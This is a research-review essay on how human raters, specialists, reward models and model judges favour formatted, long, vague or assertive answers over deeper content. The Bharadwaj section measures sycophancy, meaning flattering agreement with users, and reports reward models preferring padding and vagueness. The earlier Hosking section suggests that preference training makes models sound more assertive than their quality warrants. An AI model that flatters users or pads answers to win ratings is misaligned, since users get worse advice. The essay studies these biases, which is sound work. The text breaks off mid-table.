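Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what a single overall score leaves out. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A different group marked whether it had any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance or a false statement. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request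 lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less.

Part of that gap may be noise. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. If people mark an error unreliably, it will appear to matter less in a calculation like this one, however much they care about it.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. The researchers planted some texts that a model had written for a different request, and the crowdworkers correctly scored these lower than the texts around them more than 97% of the time. But they also rated the planted texts as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole text and let it influence how they rate each quality.

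A second experiment tested the effect of confidence. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", without showing raters these instructions, and compared the results with ordinary answers. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The crowdworkers underestimated the share of texts with factual errors by 5.3 percentage points for the cautious texts, 16.2 points for the ordinary ones and 22.3 points for the assertive ones.

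The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. So the crowdworkers can't have missed fewer errors in the cautious texts only because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. Complicated language didn't significantly change the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, though one might expect it to impress people too.

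Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show whether people prefer confident answers or find good answers more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that preference training raises assertiveness, and it rests on one model.

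Confidence, though separate from format, may also affect how raters judge depth. In the booking example, the engineer wrote "I'd suspect a queue" and explained what to conclude if the advice didn't work, while the generic list included the instruction "Add caching". If raters mistake caution for weakness, they may mark down the conditions that make an expert's advice reliable. Hosking and colleagues didn't test advice of this kind, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

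### Why raters might go by appearance

The simplest explanation for why raters reward format is that it takes less effort to judge than substance. A rater can see in a second that an answer has headings and covers five topics, but may need ten minutes and a search engine to check a single claim. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators looked for shortcuts, and expect superficial qualities to influence ratings more when the important ones are harder to check.

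Depth is even harder to check than facts. To see that the engineer's diagnosis is better than the four bullets, a rater has to know roughly how queues behave and notice that the bullets give no reason to choose one remedy over another. A rater without that knowledge has a sensible reason to choose the bullets, because they are almost certainly true and the diagnosis might be wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no preference about an answer until they are asked to rate it, and then form one from whatever they happen to notice. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

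Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in AI data by searching PRISM, a collection of ratings, for cases where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which a user said "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help. Another rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

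Ghafouri and colleagues judged that, of 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical, 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. Those shares apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' reading of each case. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for some of the cases. The researchers reply that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, but accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

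Raters who can't tell which answer is better would create a preference for lists only if they leaned towards lists, since random choices would favour each format equally often. Suppose 100 people compare the engineer's paragraph with the generic list. Ten know enough to see that the paragraph is better, and choose it. The other 90 can't tell, and two in three of them choose the list because it looks more thorough. The list then wins by 60 to 40. If those 90 had split evenly, the paragraph would have won by 55 to 45.

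A reward model trained on that first result would favour the list as strongly as in the earlier flood example, where both answers made the same points. Its training data would not show that everyone who could judge the content chose the other answer.

The idea that undecided raters lean towards lists is a guess, but there is evidence that inconsistent raters can lean in a common direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

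Raters also differ in what they like. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside cases with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

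Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. In one pair, the responses used 356 and 53 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Format contributed to 20% and 32%. Some of these disagreements were about whether to use lists and headings at all, and others were about how to arrange them. Errors contributed to only 14% and 24%, partly because raters can miss an error or disagree about how much it matters.

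So the preference for long and formatted answers is an average over people with different tastes, some of whom would have preferred the 53 words about the necklace.

### When structure comes with better content

When two answers are equally deep, a rater is right to choose the one that is easier to read, so preferring the formatted answer isn't necessarily a mistake. LMSYS acknowledges that human preference depends on an answer's style as well as its content.

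Some evidence also suggests that raters care most about content. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgements of whether an answer was correct agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of its overall quality. The most obvious explanation is that raters prefer correct answers, but the misplaced texts in Hosking's experiment suggest that raters can also decide that an answer is good and then assume it is correct.

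The harder problem is that format and content tend to improve together. Style control handles one case of this, in which better models write longer answers, because its formula estimates a separate strength for each model. The weight on length therefore comes mostly from votes where the length gap was unusual for those two models. But an answer may be unusually long because it contains more substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

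Scale AI included loading time in the formula and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, though hardly anybody enjoys waiting. It suggests that users may associate a delay with careful thought, but acknowledges that some other difference between the answers could be responsible. Perhaps the slower answers were just better. A positive weight on lists likewise doesn't prove that users like lists.

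Using style control to remove the effect of length gives a fairer ranking if voters reward length for its own sake. But if an answer is long because it explains why one remedy should come before another, the adjustment also removes some of the credit for that explanation.

More votes of the same kind won't separate the effect of format from that of content, because the models choose both together. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials instead. The obvious trial would show people the same content in two formats to measure how much they like lists when nothing else differs. To measure how much depth they would give up for a list, the trial would also have to compare the engineer's paragraph with the four bullets, and the engineer's numbered steps with the generic prose, and include some raters who know how databases behave.

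## Do experts and lay readers judge the same answer differently?

If lay raters can't recognise depth, hiring specialists instead would help only if specialists judge the same answers differently, and do so reliably. Their ratings could also favour answers that don't help most users, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't specialists. An answer that impresses an engineer may be no use to the owner of a small booking company.

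Experts and lay readers disagree most clearly about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three models from 2024 and writers with a master's degree in creative writing to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared unlabelled pairs, one passage by a human and one by a model, and chose the better written. The odds ratios in the paper imply that 28 readers with the same degree chose the model's passage about 27% of the time, while 516 college-educated general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

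The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. Perhaps most of them had no firm view and leaned slightly towards the smoother passage, like the undecided raters in the earlier example of the engineer's paragraph. They may also have had different tastes. Unlike the general readers, the trained readers penalised passages that an AI detector could easily identify, partly because of the clichés in them. A cliché in a story is a bit like a generic point in advice, because both mainly bother people who have seen them many times.

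When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on a single author's complete works, trained readers chose its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in majority votes. Before fine-tuning, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons and lay judges in 44.0%. Fine-tuning reduced this 38.7-point gap to 6.7 points. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which ordinary readers preferred AI writing, in one case to Shakespeare's, while literary experts preferred the work of professional writers.

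Results from fiction may not fully apply to advice, since nobody has to act on a short story. The trained readers in the first study had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own.

### What specialists ask for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied advice more directly by interviewing five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, wrote down what a good answer should contain, and then revised these criteria after seeing three answers from models.

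For a request about breakfast cereal, a dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts, which would leave the reader to choose a cereal. Like the engineer, the dietitians also wanted answers to include follow-up questions. No lay participant asked for this before seeing the models' answers.

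At first, only the lay participants wrote criteria about visual format. After reading the models' answers, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8, about as many as the lay participants added at that stage. One dietitian now wanted a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations.

Five people per group is very few, but the change matters for preference training because raters always see the format of answers before choosing between them. It suggests that specialists may also come to reward lists, even if they wouldn't have asked for them. Sometimes they will be right to, since a list of foods is easy to use when shopping.

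### How much expertise a rater needs

A database researcher is an expert compared with most people, but may know little about computer vision. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in expertise affect how people judge long research reports written by AI systems that search the scientific literature.

One study compared people's rankings of reports with automatic scores. A model judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) checks how much of the necessary content a report covers, how many of its paragraphs are relevant, and how well its citations support its claims. The report's score is the average of these measures. Five human judges, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, ranked three reports on the same question, with ties allowed. This gave three pairs of reports to compare with the automatic scores.

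Four of the annotators, all computer scientists, first judged reports as near-experts, each on five existing questions that they had picked as within or near their field. Then all five judged reports as deep experts, each on five new questions that they had written about a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The near-experts agreed with the automatic score on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

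These percentages are weak evidence by themselves. They represent 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75. If depth of expertise made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The gap also reversed when annotators judged relevance separately, with deep experts agreeing with the model judge on 54.7% of pairs and near-experts on 43.3%.

A follow-up provides stronger evidence for the conclusion. The researchers revisited 151 passages where an annotator and the model judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed the annotator the model's reasoning when it was available. Annotators kept their own verdict about one time in six, both as near-experts and as deep experts. But they switched to the model's verdict more often as near-experts, and tended to call the difference subjective as deep experts. Since these were largely the same people, the likely explanation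 is that a plausible argument is more persuasive to someone who knows the topic less well.

An earlier study also found that a model judge often disagrees with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their own fields. The model judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Random guessing would have agreed about half the time.

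Specialists also disagree with each other. When Hwang and colleagues assigned computer science questions at random, two annotators gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. Format can't explain much of this, because the researchers had given all the reports the same format. Ties explain a lot of the disagreement. The 55.0% figure counts it as a disagreement when only one annotator called a tie, and giving half credit for such cases raises the figure to 82.9%. The annotators also had different priorities. One preferred reports that were relevant and covered the topic well, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims. A reward model trained on their choices would learn some mixture of these priorities.

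Even raters with deep expertise can miss mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the relevant field, and chose the three reports they felt most confident judging. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source did support.

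The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five contained an error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists evidently accepted many claims they should have questioned. Huang and colleagues point out that a single claim can take hours to verify.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds with increasingly capable agents. The agents' evidence must account for some of this improvement, but the specialists still had to decide when to believe it.

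Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than reliability. Hwang's annotators earned about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, or roughly $25 per ranking. At that rate, one such ranking for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $800,000, which a large developer can afford. But if the specialists work quickly and alone, their rankings may still reflect only first impressions.

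### When the reader is the authority

For some answers, the expert's verdict isn't obviously right. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and models judge 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used 21 questions from four rating schemes, including one about how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

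On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, typical agreement was 0.58 between two experts, 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers, and 0.60 between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating the problem as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the reply validated those feelings.

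For six of the questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. These agreed better with the crowdworkers' ratings (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). If the purpose of a reply is to make someone feel understood, that person's opinion should matter a lot. However, Kumar and colleagues suspect politeness may have inflated both the support seekers' and the crowdworkers' ratings, which would make them look more alike than they were.

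That kind of argument doesn't work for the slow web service, because the owner of the booking company can judge whether the advice was clear but not whether the database is causing the delay.

### Advice from models and from people

Specialists don't always prefer answers written by other specialists. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum, each with an answer from a licensed therapist, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers on five-point scales, without telling the raters that some came from a model.

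Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support, respect and answering the question. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. Yet about three quarters of the public would rather see a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend a model for the kind of advice given in therapy.

These opinions are compatible because a therapist who sees a patient can ask questions and notice how the patient reacts, which isn't possible in a forum post. The therapists' forum answers were also much shorter than the models' and may not have been the therapists' best work. Wang and colleagues note that an answer people rate poorly could still help them more than one they rate highly.

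Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, studied advice on everyday well-being, using 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline. The 161 raters worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources and counselling, though the researchers admit this may not make them experts. On seven-point scales, the raters judged advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 more effective, clearer and better tailored than the top-voted Reddit comment. The models' lead grew when the raters considered the benefit over several months. But the comments came from Reddit users, so this doesn't show that the models beat professionals.

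A second experiment used a model to improve the top-voted comments in two ways. In one version, the model found and filled gaps by itself, which increased the average length from 113 words to 317. In the other, it made the changes that the earlier raters had requested and kept the comments to about 120 words. A new group of 49 raters compared these with two revised versions of GPT-4o's advice. Overall, they ranked the long revisions of the Reddit comments first and, strikingly, the short ones last, even though the short ones included those requested changes. The extra 200 words in the long revisions may have contained good advice.

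A study of financial advice had a different result. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum member. They kept the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. On seven-point scales, 285 US adults rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including readability, trust and how well the advice fitted the situation.

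This complicates the idea that lay readers simply like the way models write, although the "AI style" here was the researchers' own neutral, analytical version. Readers rated the planner's version 0.39 standard deviations higher than the AI version for fit, or how well the advice suited the case, even though both recommended the same thing for the same reasons. In an exploratory comparison, labelling the AI version as an expert's raised its fit rating by 0.47 standard deviations, with the wording unchanged. These readers judged fit partly by how the advice sounded and who had supposedly written it.

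### Is an expert's answer what a novice needs?

There is a reasonable case for giving novices a plain, general answer. If the owner of the booking company doesn't know how to measure how busy a database is, the engineer's percentages won't help, but the generic list still gives four things to look up or ask a contractor about. Readers often like such clarity. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people compared model-written and human-written articles, and 62% of their responses favoured the model-written ones for clarity.

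The opposing argument is that novices can't see what a general answer omits. An owner who reads "Add more servers" and buys one may be satisfied, never having learned that moving the scheduled reports would have cost almost nothing. Kapadia's relabelled advice supports this view, because a reader who could tell whether advice fitted the case wouldn't need the label. The preference for clear Covid-19 articles is consistent with it, since novices can judge clarity. These studies only collected opinions, and researchers would have to follow people who acted on the advice to find out which kind of answer serves novices better.

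An answer can be plain without being general, however, and specialists often want plain answers. After reading the models' answers, the dietitians interviewed by Szymanski and colleagues added an average of 4.2 criteria about being easy to understand, while the lay participants added 1.8. One dietitian wanted an answer to avoid the term "glycemic index", whereas a model's criteria for the same scenario required the answer to explain how the index related to refined grains. A maths teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step because the student wouldn't need the others until that one was done. These specialists were leaving things out to suit a particular reader, which also takes expertise.

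Readers differ on what is plain enough. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated how hard it would be to follow a model's advice on dealing with abuse through phones and other technology, and how confident they would feel following it. Their ratings agreed poorly on both.

Experts may also be unable to describe everything they do when helping a novice. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied replies to schoolchildren's maths mistakes. In one exchange, a student calculated 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. Without guidance, GPT-4o worked through the whole sum and gave the answer, 56. With guidance based on experts' replies, it asked the student what 6 times 9 was and then what adding 2 would make, which gave less information but left the student something to work out.

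The researchers then gave different guidance to people with no experience of tutoring maths and compared their replies with those of expert teachers. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. The "expert–novice gap" in this study is therefore the difference in scores between replies written by experts and by novices, and doesn't measure how the two groups would rate the same reply. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With a three-step method that experts had described in interviews, the gap was 0.43 points. With steps that GPT-4o had derived from 320 real exchanges, the gap nearly disappeared.

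GPT-4o's steps did better than the experts' own account mainly because they led to more caring replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. The steps included acknowledging the student's effort and ending with encouragement, while the experts' account listed encouragement as only one of many strategies tutors could use.

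## Do reward models and model judges exaggerate the preference?

Researchers have shown reward models and model judges the same content in two formats and recorded which version they chose, sometimes asking people about the same pairs. Like people, the models favour lists, and most do so more consistently than a single person does. Vague answers are a bigger problem, because models often choose them when people don't.

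### Removing a list or bold text

Zhang and colleagues took answers that seven small open models had written to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They picked answers that contained a particular format and removed it, so the two versions of each answer differed only in that format. They made 200 pairs for each format and had several models compare the two versions. A model with no preference should choose the formatted version about half the time.

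| Model | Type | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model judge | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | Model judge | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | Trained to compare pairs | 93.5% | 97% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Reward model | 84% | 77.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 50.5% | 98% |

All six models favoured bold text, and all but ArmoRM clearly favoured lists. (For a seventh model, Zephyr, the paper gives two different figures for lists, 50% and 82%.) ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may be why it was neutral on lists. But it chose the bold version almost every time, so a reward model can be neutral on one format and still favour another.

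These percentages count a tie as half a win. This matters for GPT-4 Turbo, which called a tie in 53% of pairs, according to the paper's more detailed results. It chose the list in 44.5% and the plain version in 2.5%, which works out at 71%, not 75.75%. When it didn't call a tie, it chose the list about 95% of the time. FsfairX gives each answer a score and never had a tie. It chose the plain version in 31.5% of pairs, far more often than GPT-4 Turbo did, even though their overall percentages are close.

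A high percentage also doesn't show that a model's preference is strong. In the earlier flood example, raters chose the list 60 times in 100, and a reward model learned to score lists about 0.4 points higher. If that reward model compares two versions with identical content, the list will score higher in 100% of pairs, even though the model has learned the raters' mild preference perfectly. Some exaggeration is therefore unavoidable when developers use scores to pick winners.

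Format can also outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but then preferred a formatted version of A to B. One question was what the last word at the end of the world would be, and who would say it. Answer A described five imaginary scenarios, while B discussed the Book of Revelation and Dostoevsky, which the researchers considered deeper. GPT-4 preferred A once it had numbers and bold headings. As printed, the formatted version even leaves out who says "Oops" in the first scenario, which was half of the question. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

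Developers had already noticed a similar problem with length. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own answers. In data from 258 models, the answers GPT-4 chose were on average 36% longer than the ones it rejected, compared with 20% for human votes on Chatbot Arena. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different prompts and answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which uses logistic regression to predict how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. LMSYS later used a similar method with human votes. Correcting only for length still lets a model gain from lists and bold text.

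The format-removal test uses 50% as the correct result, which assumes that a list has no value to a reader. To find out whether models exaggerate a human preference, researchers also have to ask people to judge the same pairs.

### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: structure (mainly lists), length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user). GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add more of one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions had been rewritten, because rewriting tends to change other things too, such as how smoothly a text reads.

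Four reward models, three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and human raters compared the versions. Three people rated each of 100 pairs per feature. For four of the features, the raters were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a test for this kind of work. Three of the paper's authors rated the vagueness pairs, because those questions were about research on language processing and needed specialist knowledge.

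The researchers measured two things. Skew is how often a model chooses the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from that of most raters:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. For pair $i$, $m_i$ is 1 if the model chooses the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ records the majority's choice in the same way. Suppose a model and a group of people compare ten pairs of vague and specific answers, with 1 for the vague one:

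| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's skew is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the people's is 30%. They disagree on five of the ten pairs (1 to 4 and 7), so miscalibration is 50%. Miscalibration is larger than the 30-point gap in skew because it counts every disagreement, while disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Choosing by coin toss would also give a miscalibration of 50% on average, whatever people preferred.

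### Structure: a preference people share

The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. Most raters chose it about as often, and the models' miscalibration was about 15%, the lowest for any feature. On this evidence, the preference for lists did not originate in the reward models.

But the low figure doesn't show that the reward models can identify when a list is useful. If a model and a group of people each picked the structured version in a random 89.5% of pairs, they would disagree on about 19% of them (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The reward models disagreed with people only slightly less often than that, so they were poor at identifying the few pairs where people preferred prose.

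The comparison also depends on whether the model is measured against a majority of raters or a single rater. About 81% of individual votes on structure matched the majority's choice. If the majority chose the structured version in nine pairs out of ten, a single rater must have chosen it roughly three times in four. Taking a majority strengthens a shared leaning. If three people each have a 75% chance of choosing the list, most of them will choose it 84% of the time. Always picking the answer with the higher score strengthens a leaning in a similar way. The same reward model can therefore look biased compared with one rater and accurate compared with a majority.

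The reward models' training data contained a milder preference. All four models were trained on a collection called Skywork, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 65.5% corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 points, easily enough to decide between two otherwise equal answers. Answers in ordinary training pairs also differ in content, so the preference for structure should be lower there than the 89.5% from the controlled test.

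Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, but some of them weren't. Skywork includes a dataset called OffsetBias. To build it, Park, Jwa and colleagues (*OffsetBias*, 2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 write deliberately faulty answers and paired these with better ones. The label in such a pair was set by how the researchers made it, not by a rater. The 65.5% therefore describes well what the reward models learned from, but it is a less reliable measure of what people like.

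### A smaller test with different judges

A study published in 2026 found a wider gap between models and people. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model write the same content twice, once as plain prose and once with headings, bullets and bold text. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of these pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, one of them in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it far more often:

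| Judge | Chose the formatted version |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

With only 30 pairs and two raters, the human figure could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The two raters agreed on just 53% of pairs, so they probably had no strong preference in many cases. A third volunteer picked the first answer every time, and Soumik left those ratings out.

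The human result is lower than the nearly 90% in the larger study partly because that figure reflects majority choices. A single rater there chose structure about 75% of the time, and the upper end of Soumik's range is 70%. Differences in the questions and formatting could account for the remaining gap. The larger study deserves more weight because it had 100 pairs and hundreds of raters, while Soumik's adds evidence about individual judges. GPT-4o matched the two people closely, which shows that a capable model judge doesn't have to prefer formatted answers.

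Soumik also tested the judges on a full set of 50 pairs, each shown in both orders, and found that their preference depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version of every maths answer. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o clearly preferred prose. This difference is partly sensible, because headings and separate steps can help a reader follow a calculation but seldom improve a story. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so they don't cover the models of late 2026.

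### Vagueness: a preference people don't share

Vague answers produced a different result. To create them, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer "broad in scope rather than deep in explanation of any single point", which is close to a definition of a generic answer. In the paper's example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being.

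The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Their miscalibration was over 50%, so they predicted people's choices slightly worse than chance. The model judges also differed from people more on vagueness than on most other features. The human raters agreed with each other more on vagueness than on any other feature, with about 86% of individual votes matching the majority.

Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. These averages don't apply to lists, because people liked structure and disliked several of the other features.

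Length is one of those. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but a majority of raters chose it in only 33.7%. Longer answers usually win on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4o had lengthened these answers without being asked to add anything useful. People probably like long answers when the length brings more content, and dislike padding. The reward models seem to have learned to reward length itself. They also chose the version with more jargon more often than people did, in 47.5% of pairs compared with 20.9%.

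The result for vagueness calls for caution because the raters were specialists who had designed the test and knew what it was for. Their choices show that people who know a field prefer specific answers about it, but not that ordinary users do. A lay reader might well find the vague version more complete. The crowdworkers' dislike of padding and jargon suggests otherwise, but nobody asked them about vagueness.

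The other reason is that the vague answers may have differed in format too. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is divided into eight labelled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific one is continuous prose. If many pairs were like this, some of the apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for lists. A cleaner test would put both versions in the same format, as with the engineer's advice and the generic list for the slow web service.

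Even so, the contrast between structure and vagueness changes what there is to worry about. If reward models only overrated lists, developers could remove the bias and lose little, since the same points would remain in another format. A reward model that prefers broad claims to a full explanation will favour the generic list over the engineer's diagnosis in any format. (Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models to reduce these biases, a remedy that belongs with the others later on.)

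### Familiar facts and impressive details

Park and colleagues found a related bias by studying the mistakes of several model judges, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They gave the judges pairs in which one answer was clearly better and looked for patterns in the cases the judges got wrong. They tested each suspected bias on more examples and kept it only if most of the judges did consistently worse on those examples. This left six biases, and they collected 80 test cases to illustrate them.

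One bias, called familiar knowledge bias, is a preference for an answer that repeats something well known over one that does exactly what the user asked. Suppose the booking company had said that its database was idle at peak hours. A judge with this bias might still choose the answer that recommends caching and faster queries, because that is common advice for slow websites.

Judges also showed a concreteness bias, giving more credit to answers with numbers, cited sources and technical terms, even when those answers were wrong. A judge that rejected the engineer's reasoning could therefore still prefer an answer with an invented statistic about caching. This bias is compatible with a preference for vagueness if judges respond to visible signs of quality, such as broad coverage or precise-looking detail, without checking whether the answer is right for the case at hand.

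More capable judges are better at resisting the appeal of answers that only look good. LLMBar is a benchmark of paired answers, some chosen so that the worse answer looks attractive. On ordinary pairs, GPT-3.5 picked the better answer 80.5% of the time and GPT-4o 96.5%. On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 fell to 31.0%, well below chance, and GPT-4o to 79.0%.

### Restyling scientific ideas

A more recent study, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked at how model judges assess research ideas, a task where depth matters a great deal. Developers use these judges to decide which ideas to pursue because AI systems can now propose ideas far faster than anyone can test them. Ji, Li and colleagues took 600 ideas from published papers and had a model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the wording, making it longer, more confident or more visionary, so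 the study concerns persuasive writing rather than lists. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful content.

People checked 240 of the pairs meant to differ only in style and rated 92.5% as keeping the same substance. The figure was 87.5% for the most promotional variant, so some of the judges' apparent reactions to hype may have been to changed content.

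One test compared a strong idea in plain language with a weak idea in persuasive language. Four general-purpose judges, each given three amounts of background literature, scored the strong idea higher only 55.4% of the time on average. When the ideas differed in substance but the language didn't favour the weaker one, the judges scored the stronger idea higher 50.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so a figure near 50% doesn't mean the judges were guessing.

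The averages also hide huge differences. With no background literature, the judges gave the strong, plain idea the higher score this often:

| Judge | Strong idea scored higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% |

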